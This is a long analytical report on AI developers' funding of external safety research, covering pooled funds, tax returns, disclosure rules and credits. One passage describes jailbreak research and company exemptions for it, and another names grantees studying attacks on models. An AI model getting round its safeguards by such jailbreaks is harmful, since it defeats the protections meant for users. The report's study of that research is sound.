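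The Forum wrote that the 11 grantees "have received more than $5 million", an average of at least $455,000. It did not give individual sums, but the calls capped each grant at $600,000, so the total was at most $6.6m unless the fund relaxed that limit. "Received" indicates that the money was paid out, which is clearer than the wording developers tend to use about their direct grants. However, the figure comes from the funder itself, and some grantees may still have been waiting for a last instalment.

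| Date | Step | Months since the commitment |
|---|---|---|
| 25 October 2023 | Companies and philanthropists commit over $10m | 0 |
| April 2024 | Forum announces the first awards, to invited researchers | about 6 |
| November 2024 | Fund publishes an update on its grants and opens its cybersecurity call | about 13 |
| January 2025 | Second-round calls close | about 15 |
| 12 May 2025 | Meridian announces its closure | 18.5 |
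| 11 December 2025 | Forum reports that 11 grantees have received over $5m | 25.5 |

The money in the last row took at most 25.5 months to reach researchers. By then, they had received roughly half of the original commitment, not counting the first round. This share is approximate because the Forum gives both sums as "more than" a round number. Including first-round payments would raise it above 50%, and researchers may have received half of the commitment sooner.

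The change of administrator explains only part of this delay. Meridian's notice came almost four months after the cybersecurity deadline, and the Forum named the winners seven months after that. OpenAI, by contrast, promised Superalignment Fast Grants applicants an answer within four weeks.

In December 2025 the Forum planned to spend the remaining money on narrow projects aimed at urgent bottlenecks in safety research. That money could be anything up to about $5m, minus the first-round grants and Meridian's costs. In August 2026, nearly three years after the launch, the fund's page repeated the plan and still listed only two rounds of grants. That is a long time for money meant to address an urgent problem. Holding some back may be sensible if good proposals are scarce, but that seems a weak excuse after about 90 applications were rejected.

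### Who paid into the AI Safety Fund

The Forum thanks its contributors by name but does not say how much they gave. Two of the gifts are recorded elsewhere, and only one of those came from a developer.

*Meridian Prime*, an entry in the non-profit database Cause IQ, lists a $1m grant for the AI Safety Fund from the Eric and Wendy Schmidt Fund for Strategic Innovation. This is presumably the gift that the launch statement credited to Eric Schmidt and the Forum's later pages credit to Schmidt Sciences, so a search for either name could miss it. The entry also lists $1m from Founders Pledge, a charity through which entrepreneurs give, but it was for Meridian Prime's general support and shouldn't count towards the fund.

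OpenAI's non-profit gave the AI Safety Fund $1m in 2024, its largest grant of the year, according to AllMind's short news summary, *OpenAI Nonprofit Gave $7.5 Million in 2024 Before Restructuring*. The $7.5m in the title is the non-profit's total giving for that year, not OpenAI's later gift of the same amount to the Alignment Project. The $1m may be all that OpenAI contributed to the fund, or the company may have paid in more separately.

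Because just $2m has been traced to donors, the developers' share can be estimated only within wide limits. If the fund raised exactly $10m and OpenAI's non-profit counts as a developer, developers gave between $1m (the non-profit's gift) and $9m (everything except Schmidt's $1m), or 10% to 90% of the total. If Anthropic, Google and Microsoft each matched OpenAI's $1m, the share was 40%, but that is a guess based on OpenAI's gift alone.

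Summaries of Meridian Prime's finances don't narrow this range much. Impala, another database, puts Meridian Prime's 2024 operating budget at around $1.9m. That is the most it could have paid researchers that year if the figure includes grants, but the figure sets no limit if it covers only running costs. Siviq places Meridian Prime's net margin, the share of income left after expenses, at the 97th percentile of similar non-profits. One possible explanation is that backers paid into the fund in a year when it made few grants.

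The Forum's own tax returns may soon be more useful. It filed its first return in February 2025, seven and a half months after its financial year ended. At that pace, the return for July 2025 to June 2026 would appear around February 2027. If the Forum paid the second-round grants from its own accounts during that year, the return should list most of them with their amounts. It might also show how much money the Forum received from Meridian. It probably won't show what each company gave in 2023 and 2024, since those payments went to Meridian Prime.

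### The Alignment Project

The AI Security Institute (UK AISI) launched the larger Alignment Project in July 2025 with over £15m. In February 2026, UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* announced a total of £27m (about $36m at the exchange rate OpenAI used) and the first 60 awards. OpenAI's $7.5m (£5.6m) is three-quarters of what all the AI Safety Fund's backers together announced in 2023.

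The first round drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The Institute assessed each one for relevance, feasibility, innovation and the team's ability, then asked 101 applicants for full proposals and helped them improve their plans and budgets. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then assessed the full proposals. Fewer than 8% of the original applicants won a grant, including 59% of those who wrote a full proposal. The winners are spread over eight countries, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

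Many of the projects are unlike the work a company would assign its engineers. The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are applying the theory of incentives and information to the control of AI systems, including what happens when designers deliberately make a system forget things. At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are working on a training method whose results follow a known probability distribution, which could help developers predict what kind of model they will get. This is close to the conceptual and theoretical work that OpenAI said it wanted outsiders to pursue.

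OpenAI says grants are typically between £50,000 and £1m, and some teams also get computing and expert support. Sixty grants in that range could total between £3m and £60m. The fund's total limits the average grant to £450,000, and the actual average is probably lower if the Institute kept some money for later rounds. The Institute's announcement links to a full list of recipients but does not give the total for the first round.

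#### The developers' share

OpenAI is the only developer whose contribution to the Alignment Project is given in the February announcements. It contributed £5.6m, so developers provided at least 21% of the fund. Microsoft joined at the same time, along with an Australian government department, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, Sympatico Ventures and Renaissance Philanthropy. If all £12m of new money came from OpenAI and these other new partners, Microsoft gave at most £6.4m, and the two developers together provided between 21% and 44% of the fund.

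Anthropic and Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, were already backers at the launch. The first £15m includes their contributions, along with money from British and Canadian public bodies, Schmidt Sciences and other philanthropies. The February announcements don't break this sum down, so they don't give enough detail to set a useful upper limit on the developers' total share. They also don't separate cash from computing, and AWS may well have given some of its support as credits.

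The Institute lists Renaissance Philanthropy as a partner, and OpenAI writes that Renaissance is "supporting the grant's administration". OpenAI's money may therefore pass through two organisations before it reaches a university. OpenAI does not mention a fee or explain who holds the money at each stage.

#### Payments and the second round

The government reported that 60 projects had won grants and wrote that the £27m "will now be made available". These figures are for awards and commitments. Neither the Institute nor the department gave a figure for payments in February, so the share of the money paid out by then is unknown. It was probably low, since the winners had only just learned of their grants.

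The first awards came about seven months after the launch. The wait was much shorter for OpenAI's contribution, because the company announced its gift after the Institute had reviewed the proposals. OpenAI expected the money to pay for more of the vetted projects in that round. A developer that wants its money to reach researchers quickly might add it to a competition that already has more good proposals than it can fund.

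In February the Institute planned to open a second round in the summer of 2026. It did not say how much of the £27m it was keeping for that round, and OpenAI's £5.6m was meant for the first. The size of the second round therefore depended on how much of the other backers' money remained and on any new gifts.

### Does pooling make the research more independent?

A pooled fund lets a company pay for research without choosing who does it. OpenAI states that its gift to the Alignment Project doesn't "create a new program or selection process, nor influence the existing process". This is OpenAI's own assurance, but the timing supports it. Reviewers had already assessed the proposals, so the gift could only change how many of them the Institute funded. The assurance doesn't cover future gifts, so OpenAI could stay out of the next round without breaking it if the first 60 projects produced results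 that embarrassed the company.

Using outside reviewers doesn't remove every conflict of interest. LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, won a grant to develop an AI system that is less inclined to act on its own. Bengio also sits on the Alignment Project's advisory board, which the government describes as leading the project. Neither announcement mentions whether he recused himself, though the board may have had no say over individual awards, and LawZero's work fits the fund's aims well. Sydney Levine, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, is also on the board, although Google isn't among the listed backers.

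The AI Safety Fund has a weaker claim to independence than it had at the start. Its 2024 calls for proposals described it as independent of its funders, and an earlier version of the Frontier Model Forum's page stated that Meridian Prime administered it "independently". Experts from AI companies sat on the advisory committee, but a separate organisation ran the process. Since Meridian closed, the Forum has managed the fund directly. Each voting member of the Forum appoints one of its directors, according to Siviq's copy of the Forum's tax return, so the companies whose models the researchers test control the body that pays for the tests.

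The second-round grants fund research that could produce bad news for developers, so they don't look like the choices of an industry protecting itself. FAR.AI is measuring a gap between safety and attackers in language models, and Illinois is studying the cybersecurity risks of agents that operate a computer. The companies have more influence over which kinds of question are eligible. A researcher who wanted to study a model before its release, or who needed three years, could not have applied in the second round. Some of these limits are normal for a small fund, but the restriction to released models rules out research on systems that companies use internally, which outsiders already know least about. An independent board, like the one that spent BP's research money after the 2010 oil spill, could choose the research questions as well as judge the responses.

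The more practical argument for pooling is that funders share the work of choosing grants. OpenAI handled over 1,000 mental-health proposals to give away at most $2m. The Institute handled slightly fewer for a fund of about $36m, and every backer benefited from the same review. Applicants also save time, because one proposal reaches a dozen funders. The AI Safety Fund also asked applicants for permission to show strong proposals to other philanthropists, which may have helped some applicants it rejected. Neither fund stated its running costs in these announcements, so the saving is plausible but unmeasured.

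However, a pool can fail for reasons unrelated to the research. Meridian lost its other business and was laying off staff while applicants to the AI Safety Fund waited on it. A company that pays its own grants avoids this risk. A government institute is less likely to go bankrupt, though a minister could cut its budget or change its priorities.

Pooling also lets a company take credit without naming a sum. Anthropic and Microsoft have supported both funds, but these records don't show how much they gave to either. A company that contributed £50,000 would appear on the same list as one that contributed £5m. OpenAI published the size of its gift to the Alignment Project, and the other backers could have done the same. The administrators could also require backers to publish their contributions as a condition of being listed. Some companies might then give less or stay away, but a backer that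 would leave rather than disclose its contribution was probably not giving very much.

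## What tax filings show about the OpenAI Foundation, and what Anthropic's fund need not file

The non-profit that controls OpenAI must report its grants every year on a Form 990, so its tax returns help trace OpenAI's money. The non-profit changed its name from OpenAI Inc. to the OpenAI Foundation in October 2025.

OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024 lists the recipient, amount and purpose of every grant, details that developers' announcements rarely include. Asked on the form whether it publishes its governing documents, conflict-of-interest policy and accounts, the non-profit answered, "No documents available to the public except as required by law." Without the filing requirement, outsiders would probably know very little about these grants.

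### How to read the return

On the first page of the form, the non-profit reported $7,610,333 in "grants and similar amounts paid" for 2024 and $2,641,712 for 2023. An attachment called Schedule I names each US organisation that received more than $5,000. Grants to individuals and foreign organisations go elsewhere on the form, but the non-profit answered no for both on a checklist near the front. Its 22 Schedule I entries add up to exactly the 2024 total, so the list is complete. At least one online copy prints the schedule twice, so adding up all the entries in that file gives $15.2m.

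The meaning of "paid" depends on the accounting basis. Under cash accounting, an organisation records a grant when the money leaves its bank account. Under accrual accounting, it records the grant when it takes on a firm obligation, so a three-year grant may appear in full in the first year, before most of the money has gone out. At the end of 2024, the non-profit had total liabilities of $616,733 and entered nothing on the line for grants payable. Even if all those liabilities were unpaid grants, about $7m of the $7.6m had already gone out. The return is therefore good evidence of what the non-profit paid out as well as what it awarded.

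The return's description of the year's achievements is a less reliable guide. It mentions OpenAI's video model Sora, the free release of a small reasoning model and research on teaching models safety rules. The non-profit can't have paid for these, because it spent only about $165,000 on anything other than grants. WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026), an Associated Press report, cites Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, who cautioned that the tax forms were not well suited to capturing OpenAI's activities or how far they served its charitable mission. That is a fair objection to judging OpenAI as a whole by its return, but the form works well for identifying who received grants.

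The main weakness of tax filings is delay. US charities whose year ends in December have until mid-May to file and can get a six-month extension on request. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, signed the 2024 return on 17 November 2025, so a grant from January 2024 could stay out of public view for almost two years. The figures are also unaudited, although an independent accountant compiled or reviewed the accounts and Altman signed under penalty of perjury.

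### The safety grants of 2024

Judging by the purposes on Schedule I, 16 of the 22 grants were for safety research.

| Recipient | Amount | Purpose on the return |
|---|---|---|
| Carnegie Mellon University | $950,000 | Superalignment research |
| University of California, Berkeley | $950,000 | Superalignment research |
| Stanford University | $524,000 | Superalignment research |
| Harvard University | $518,000 | Superalignment research |
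| Princeton University | $420,000 | Superalignment research |
| University of Michigan (two grants) | $272,000 | Superalignment research |
| EleutherAI | $250,000 | Superalignment research |
| Toyota Technological Institute, Chicago | $230,000 | Superalignment research |
| University of Virginia | $200,000 | Superalignment research |
| University of Texas at Austin | $180,000 | Superalignment research |
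| Cornell University | $150,000 | Superalignment research |
| University of Pennsylvania | $150,000 | Superalignment research |
| Washington University in St. Louis | $133,000 | Superalignment research |
| Meridian Prime | $1,000,000 | AI Safety Fund |
| Center for AI Safety | $333,333 | Research to ensure AI safety |
| **All safety grants** | **$6,260,333** | |

Safety research therefore accounted for 82% of the non-profit's grants in 2024. The other six grants, worth $1.35m, funded work on causes such as small-scale farming, economic opportunity and an AI tutor for school districts.

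Of the $6.26m, $5.26m (69% of the year's grants) went directly to universities and research groups. The other $1m went to the AI Safety Fund, which still had to choose recipients and pay them. The $5.26m also had to cover overhead. If the universities kept to OpenAI's cap of 10% of direct costs, about $4.5m of the $4.9m in superalignment grants was left for research.

The schedule lists institutions but not projects or lead researchers. The two Michigan grants, of $102,000 and $170,000, probably went to separate teams, but a reader can't tell what either team studied.

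### Where is the rest of the $10m?

The 14 superalignment grants almost certainly belong to the Superalignment Fast Grants, the $10m programme that OpenAI and Eric Schmidt announced in December 2023. The smallest is $102,000 and the largest is $950,000, which fits the programme's range of $100,000 to $2m. They total $4,927,000, or 49% of the promised $10m.

Little of the other $5.1m can have passed through the non-profit by the end of 2025. The competition opened only in December 2023, so OpenAI is unlikely to have paid any winners that year. In 2025 nearly all of the non-profit's giving went to a programme for community groups, which seems to have left at most about $1m for anything else. At least $4m of the $10m must therefore have come from another source, been paid after 2025 or never been paid.

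Schmidt may have paid his share directly. The operating company may also have paid some of the grants, especially any to individuals, who could apply but don't appear on the non-profit's return. Neither the company nor Schmidt personally has to file a Form 990, so the missing half could have reached researchers without leaving a public record. The return therefore doesn't show that OpenAI broke its promise.

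It is also unclear whose money the non-profit spent. It received $5,023,159 in contributions in 2023, compared with $1,611 the year before and $4,433 the year after. The 2023 figure is close to the total of the 14 grants and to half of the $10m. If Schmidt provided at least half of the programme's money, as the unsourced forum comment claimed, and paid it through the non-profit, the grants in the table could be his money. In that case, OpenAI's share would be the missing part.

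That is a guess based on two similar numbers, and one entry on the return is evidence against it. All contributions from 2020 to 2024 are classed as public support, so no private donor gave more than about $177,000 in total. A gift made through a public charity, such as a donor-advised fund (an account from which a donor recommends grants), might not be subject to that limit. OpenAI could resolve this by stating who paid for which grants.

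### Community grants in 2025

The non-profit gave away more than five times as much in 2025 as in 2024, but apparently almost none of it for safety research. The New York Times obtained the 2025 return and reported about $41m in grants to over 200 organisations, as quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) reports nearly the same amount for a single programme, which gave $40.5m to 208 non-profits that year. That programme was the People-First AI Fund, a $50m initiative for community organisations.

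The People-First AI Fund doesn't pay for safety research. *Statement on OpenAI's Nonprofit and PBC* (Taylor, 2025) lists its areas as AI literacy and public understanding, community innovation, and economic opportunity. Bret Taylor chairs OpenAI's board, so this is OpenAI's own account of what the money was for.

If "about $41m" means between $40.5m and $41.5m, the $40.5m in community grants left at most $1m for everything else. Safety research would then have fallen from $6.3m in 2024, or 82% of the non-profit's grants, to at most $1m, or about 2%, in 2025. This assumes that the 2025 return includes the full $40.5m, which is likely because the number of recipients is similar. The return's Schedule I would show whether it does.

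It is less clear how much of the money the community groups had received by the end of 2025. The fund opened for applications only in September, and the non-profit had started the year with about $14m. Paying out $41m by December would have required at least $27m in new cash, presumably from the company. If it did not receive that much, it must have recorded some grants before paying them, and the 2025 figure includes money awarded but not yet paid.

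### The larger promises

OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025 gave the Foundation a large stake in the company. The Foundation committed $25bn to health and "AI resilience", its term for protecting society from the risks of AI, but gave no time frame, according to WTOP News. Without a deadline, a low disbursement rate would be little evidence of whether the Foundation is meeting its commitment.

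Accounts differ on the deadline for the Foundation's next promise. According to WTOP News, the Foundation pledged in March 2026 to grant $1bn over the next year, which would mean by March 2027. Observer reported that Taylor promised at least $1bn "this year", which would mean by December 2026. A few months later, Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder who leads the resilience programme, wrote in *Resilience in the age of AI* that the Foundation "expects to invest" more than $1bn over the next year. He may only have been repeating the March promise, but a year from his essay would end in mid-2027. "Invest" is also vaguer than "grant", since it could include buying a stake in a company.

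| Date | Statement | Stage | Part for model safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | $25bn for health and AI resilience, with no date | Commitment | Not stated |
| March 2026 | At least $1bn within about a year, across several programmes | Commitment | Not stated |
| April 2026 | First $100m for life sciences and curing diseases | Announced as grants | None |
| Mid-2026 | Over $130m for AI resilience, which the Foundation was "working to finalize" | Nearly awarded | One of four areas, no split |
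| December 2026 | $1bn approved and several hundred million dollars paid (unconfirmed press report) | Award, partly disbursed | Not stated |

These figures overlap, so they shouldn't be added together. The $100m and the $130m presumably count towards the $1bn, and much of the $1bn towards the $25bn.

#### How much of the resilience money is for AI safety?

Zaremba divides AI resilience into four areas: biosecurity, cybersecurity, AI model safety and AI's impact on young people. Model safety is closest to safety research as defined here. It covers alignment science, independent institutions to evaluate models, and public infrastructure to check that companies deploy them safely. Some of this is infrastructure rather than research, but all of it deals with how AI systems behave.

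The other areas overlap with safety research to varying degrees. A study of whether a model can help someone design a pathogen would count, but the biosecurity programme also covers protective equipment and indoor air cleaning, which are useful against any outbreak. The cybersecurity money is largely for organisations that can't afford good defences, and helping them install better software isn't research. Research on young people could include tests of a chatbot's safeguards, though Zaremba emphasises learning and development more. Economic research and the life-sciences programme have separate budgets and should be left out of the safety total.

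Zaremba doesn't say how the $130m divides among the four areas, and there is no evidence that it divides evenly. An even split would put $32.5m into model safety, about five times what the non-profit gave for all safety research in 2024. About 5% of the money would match the 2024 total, so the Foundation is likely to exceed its earlier safety funding by a wide margin if it completes these grants.

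#### The report of $1bn in approvals

In December 2026, Chinese news outlets, including 钛媒体 in *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构*, reported that the Foundation had approved $1bn in grants over the previous eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars. If this is right, the Foundation awarded the whole $1bn well before the latest deadline.

The claim is second-hand, however. 钛媒体 presents the figures as part of the tax filing, which can't be correct because that filing covers only the period to 31 December 2025. They may have come from a spokesperson, but the reports include no statement by the Foundation confirming them, so they remain unconfirmed. The first official check will probably be the Foundation's return for 2026, which may not appear until November 2027. Even a confirmed total would not show how much went to safety research. The life-sciences and resilience grants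 described above total $230m, which leaves more than three-quarters of the $1bn unexplained.

### Is this a small amount for a charity with $167bn?

At the end of 2025 the Foundation held about $140.2bn of equity in OpenAI's for-profit company and rights to another $26.8bn in shares, according to the Times article that Slashdot quotes. This made it the largest US charity by estimated assets. Its grants that year came to 0.025% of the $167bn total, and the $1bn it has promised is 0.6%. At $1bn a year, the Foundation would need 25 years to spend the $25bn it has committed.

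US law requires private foundations, which usually depend on one family or company, to spend roughly 5% of their investment assets each year. On $167bn of assets, that would be more than $8bn a year. The OpenAI Foundation is exempt because it counts as a public charity. Its 2024 return shows that it qualified with 87% public support over five years, but its total support in that period was only $8.9m. The test, which suits charities that live on donations, seems a poor fit for one whose wealth comes almost entirely from a single company.

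The non-profit's history also supports its critics. WTOP News reports that its expenses fell from $51m in 2018 to $3.3m in 2019, when OpenAI set up its for-profit business. Elon Musk, an early backer, has sued OpenAI, alleging that its leaders betrayed the charity's mission in pursuit of profit. The drop in spending partly reflects the transfer of research to the company, so small grants don't prove his case. But they make it harder for OpenAI to cite its philanthropy as evidence of that mission.

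The best defense of the Foundation is that it can't spend shares until it sells them. A Slashdot commenter called its assets "entirely theoretical money" as an insult, but the description also partly excuses the Foundation. It acquired most of its wealth when the restructuring closed in late October 2025, so it is unfair to compare a full year's grants with its year-end assets. The $41m was almost three times what the Foundation had at the start of that year.

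The non-profit also had hardly any staff to give the money away. Its 2024 return lists one employee, whom it paid $12,933. In March 2026 the Foundation was still appointing people to run its programmes and looking for an executive director.

These points explain the low figure for 2025 well, but they will be weaker excuses for low figures in 2026 and 2027. Selling 1% of the holding at its recorded value would raise about $1.7bn, if the Foundation could find buyers and was free to sell. Safety research is a small field, so a shortage of good projects might become the limit. The field had not reached that limit in early 2026, when the Alignment Project turned down 41 of the 101 teams it had asked for full proposals. Some of those projects may have deserved rejection, but a funder with billions to spend could at least have considered them.

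### What Anthropic's fund has to disclose

Anthropic has chosen a different legal form for its Public Benefit Fund. The fund will hold 5% of the company's shares if stockholders approve, according to Sultan and Shah's *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new public benefit fund* (October 2026). KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report on Anthropic's plan to sell shares to the public, gives an expected valuation of $1.5tn. At that valuation, the stake would be worth $75bn, a little under half of what the OpenAI Foundation held at the end of 2025.

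Anthropic's fund will be a limited liability company (LLC) that Anthropic wholly owns. BusinessToday's *Anthropic commits 5% of its shares to public benefit fund* contrasts this with a 501(c)(3), the tax category that includes the OpenAI Foundation. An ordinary LLC doesn't file a Form 990, so the fund won't have to publish a list of its grants.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a business that has to weigh a stated public purpose against its investors' interests. Willison (2026), a software developer, notes that such corporations don't have to make the yearly public tax filings required of non-profits. Delaware law requires them to report to their stockholders at least every two years on how they have pursued their public purpose, but the report needn't name anyone who received money.

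Anthropic plans to publish a public-benefit report and say more about the fund's governance, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’*. Anthropic can choose whether the report lists every grant. BusinessToday notes that the company had not disclosed eligibility rules or a payment timetable when it announced the fund, so outsiders can't yet tell who may apply or whether a payment is late.

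#### What the share-offering documents add

Anthropic's prospectus, the document a US company files about its finances, risks and ownership before selling shares to the public, helps to show who will control the fund. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, the seven co-founders will have 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters through a company they own together. If Anthropic puts the fund to a general vote after the shares are listed, the founders could approve it without anyone else's support, which would make the approval condition close to a formality.

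The founders would have less control over later additions. Each time Anthropic's value rises 50%, the board decides whether to add a further 2% of shares, and the separate Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect a majority of the board. Anthropic has not disclosed the baseline for these rises. If it were $1.5tn, the first addition would come at a valuation of $2.25tn and be worth $45bn. But the board has no duty to add the shares, so only the 5% should count as committed.

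Once it is listed, Anthropic will also publish regular accounts. A parent company combines its wholly owned companies' spending with its own and shows separately only the items large enough to matter to investors. A research grant is unlikely to be large enough. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8bn. A $30m grant, the top of the usual range for its Economic Futures Research Fund, would be less than 0.2% of that. Even the fund's stake may be hard to find, because shares that a wholly owned company holds in its parent normally cancel out in the combined accounts.

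Some of the money may show up in other public sources. Recipients can announce their grants, as Ukraine's digital ministry did for an OpenAI award. If Anthropic's fund gives to a US charity that makes its own grants, the charity must name its larger US recipients on its Form 990. But charities don't normally have to publish their donors' names, so a reader might see the research grants without learning that Anthropic had paid for them.

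#### Is the loss of disclosure worth it?

Anthropic says it chose the structure for "increased flexibility and scale", according to The New Indian Express' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund*. The company might make large donations to non-profits, or it might give money directly to particular groups of people, such as workers whom AI has displaced. A charity can also pay individuals, and Form 990 has a section for such payments, but they must serve a charitable purpose. A scheme that paid every worker in an industry, including those who were doing well, might not meet that test. The argument therefore has some merit for experiments in sharing AI's profits, but much less for research grants, since charities routinely fund universities and non-profit institutes.

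The legal form also affects how firmly the money is committed. A US charity has to keep its assets for charitable purposes even if its directors change their minds. Anthropic will own its fund, so a future board could close the fund and take back any money not yet given away, unless the fund's rules prevent this. Anthropic may well write such a rule, since it has promised more details on governance. Until it does, a share transfer to the fund is weaker evidence of future giving than the same transfer to a charity.

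The OpenAI Foundation must file a Form 990 and Anthropic's fund need not, mainly because their legal forms differ. OpenAI's operating company doesn't file one for its own grants either. Both companies could publish the name of each US organisation that receives more than $5,000, the amount and the purpose, as the law already requires the OpenAI Foundation to do. Anthropic could do this without losing any flexibility or turning its fund into a charity.

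## Credits, model access and fellowships in place of cash

Some of the help developers give outside researchers isn't money, or is only partly money. Credits arrive as a balance on the researcher's account with the company. Special access lets researchers do things ordinary customers can't, such as test a model before its release. A fellowship pays someone to do research for a few months, usually with a mentor from the company, while a residency may put them on the company's payroll.

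### Small credits, many applicants

Through its Researcher Access Program, OpenAI gives up to $1,000 in credits for research on subjects such as alignment, misuse, fairness and AI's effects on society. Researchers choose their own questions and can use any publicly available model. OpenAI reviews applications once a quarter, so someone who applies just after a review waits about three months for the next one. Successful applicants wait another four to six weeks for the credits, according to OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ*. Unused credits expire after a year, and a researcher who moves to another university can't take them along.

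Anthropic's programme covers only AI safety and alignment topics that the company considers high priority. It too normally gives $1,000 in credits, though it reviews applications monthly. Anthropic's *What is the External Researcher Access Program?* (2026) mentions thousands of applications a month but not how many succeed. If Anthropic approved 1,000 a year, the credits would be worth about $1m at list price.

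The sum is small even by Anthropic's standards. Its AI for Science programme offers up to $20,000 in credits, according to the University of British Columbia's 2025 notice, *Anthropic’s AI for Science Program Opens for Applications*. The Decoder's *Anthropic launches "AI for Science" grant program* gives the limit as $20,000 a month. By either account, a biologist could get at least 20 times as much as a safety researcher normally does.

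Neither programme exempts researchers from the company's usage policy. This is a problem for researchers who study jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards, because their work requires doing what the policy forbids. OpenAI tells researchers whose accounts it has suspended by mistake to appeal. Anthropic offers an exemption only to close collaborators of its employees, and the employee must start the approval process. It directs other jailbreak researchers to its bug bounty, which pays people for finding flaws. Anthropic has good reason to be careful, since an attacker could claim to be a researcher, but its approach leaves researchers who know nobody at the company with fewer options.

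### Thinking Machines' larger credits

Thinking Machines Lab offers Tinker credits worth up to $50,000 per project for safety research on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and alter. The credits pay for fine-tuning, which means training a model further on new data. The lab suggests topics such as safeguards that survive later fine-tuning and training that improves a model's defensive cyber skills more than its offensive ones, and researchers can propose others.

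*Safety Research Grants*, Thinking Machines Lab's guide for applicants, says the company will review proposals within a week of the September 2026 deadline and support the chosen teams for up to six months. Its terms say accepted teams will get their credits within 30 days of supplying the necessary paperwork. On that schedule, help would arrive much faster than it did from the AI Safety Fund, whose second-round applicants waited most of a year for the winners to be announced. Credits are easier to deliver than cash because the company only has to change a number in its own system.

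Thinking Machines Lab's *Safety Research Grant Program Terms & Conditions* (2026) encourage researchers to publish under an open licence. But researchers must send the company a copy of any work that uses its materials or mentions it, and may not publish without its written approval. The terms set no limit on the company's reasons for refusing. Even a line thanking the company for the credits needs approval, so a researcher who discloses the funding gives the company a say over the paper. Unless a university negotiates a separate agreement that overrides these terms, the company could block a paper showing that its own open-weight models are easy to misuse.

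The company also won't pay university overhead on the credits. A university that charged 10% on a $50,000 award would have to get the $5,000 elsewhere or waive the fee.

### Three values for the same credit

A team might receive $50,000 in credits at list price and use $35,000 worth before the rest expires. If providing the service costs the company 30% of the list price, the award's value could be given as $50,000 in credits offered, $35,000 in credits used, or $10,500 in cost to the company. The usage and cost figures here are invented.

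| Value | How to get it | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | Face value of the credits | How much did the company offer? |
| $35,000 | Credits used, at list price | What would a customer have paid for the same use? |
| $10,500 | 30% of the credits used | What did the company spend? |

In this example, the team used $35,000 of the award, or 70%. The face value is the right figure for a commitment, but it overstates what the team received. The $35,000 is the closest equivalent to a disbursement, so it belongs under in-kind support when counting what reached researchers.

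The $10,500 is the best measure of the company's cost if the team would otherwise have bought nothing. If the team would have spent $10,000 of its own money on the service, the company also lost the $7,000 profit on that sale, for a total cost of $17,500. Outsiders can rarely calculate either number because companies don't usually publish what it costs to serve one customer.

These figures don't measure what the credits were worth to the researchers, who might have preferred a smaller sum in cash. List prices also change. If a company halves its prices, a credit fixed in dollars buys twice as much computing, and a donor can't easily increase what a salary buys in the same way.

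Companies could avoid most of this confusion by reporting cash and credits separately. Thinking Machines did this for a programme on models that communicate with people in real time, offering grants of $100,000 with "an additional $25,000 in Tinker credits", according to company wording copied by the grants directory Granted AI. The company's safety programme, by contrast, offered only credits.

### How credits swell a headline

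The Genesis Mission, a US government programme to use AI in science, has attracted far larger sums than any safety fund. In October 2026 the White House announced that 11 technology companies had committed $2.4bn, according to CoinGape's *Anthropic Backs U.S. Genesis Mission With $150 Million to Expand Claude AI*. The article lists $1bn from the chipmaker Nvidia, $500m from its rival AMD, $200m from OpenAI and $150m each from Google and Anthropic, though this breakdown deserves some caution because CoinGape is a cryptocurrency news site. The three AI developers account for $500m, about a fifth of the total.

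The commitment consists of research tools and computing credits. CoinGape describes Anthropic's part as "funding", but researchers will get access to Claude, a coding tool and API credits, with some training and technical help. Anthropic's part averages $50m a year over three years, at whatever prices Anthropic used. The $2.4bn is therefore not comparable with the $6.3m in cash that OpenAI's non-profit granted for safety research in 2024. Anthropic's commitment also supports different work, in areas such as fusion energy and quantum computing.

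A pledge that mixes cash with in-kind support is harder to interpret, because readers can't count the whole sum as in-kind. On 15 October 2026 the Simons Foundation, which funds mathematics and basic science, announced $15m in "funding and resources" with Anthropic and OpenAI to help mathematicians adapt to AI. NDTV (2026) quotes both companies. OpenAI contributed $5m and also promised access to models and computing, so its $5m appears to be cash. Anthropic described its $5m as "funding, compute, and Claude access", so cash could make up anywhere from almost none to almost all of it.

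If the foundation supplied the other $5m in cash, the initiative has between $10m and $15m to spend on workshops, conferences and similar activities. This money supports mathematics, so none of it should be included in a total for AI safety.

Companies can also offer access without stating its dollar value. *OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access* (Axios, 2026) reported that in July 2026 OpenAI announced free use of its advanced models through 2027 for academics, mainly in science and mathematics. At a hypothetical price of $100 a month, 17 months of access for 100,000 people would have a list value of $170m. OpenAI would have spent much less if many of them rarely logged in. Some safety researchers may benefit, but counting the whole offer as safety support would greatly overstate that support.

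### What the fellowships provide

Fellowships include a large cash element, paid to a person instead of an institution, so university overhead doesn't reduce it. Anthropic opened its programme with a call for 10 to 15 fellows to start in March 2025. By November 2026 Anthropic counted more than 200 past and current fellows. Fellows work for four months on empirical questions that match the company's research priorities, and they aim to produce a public result such as a paper.

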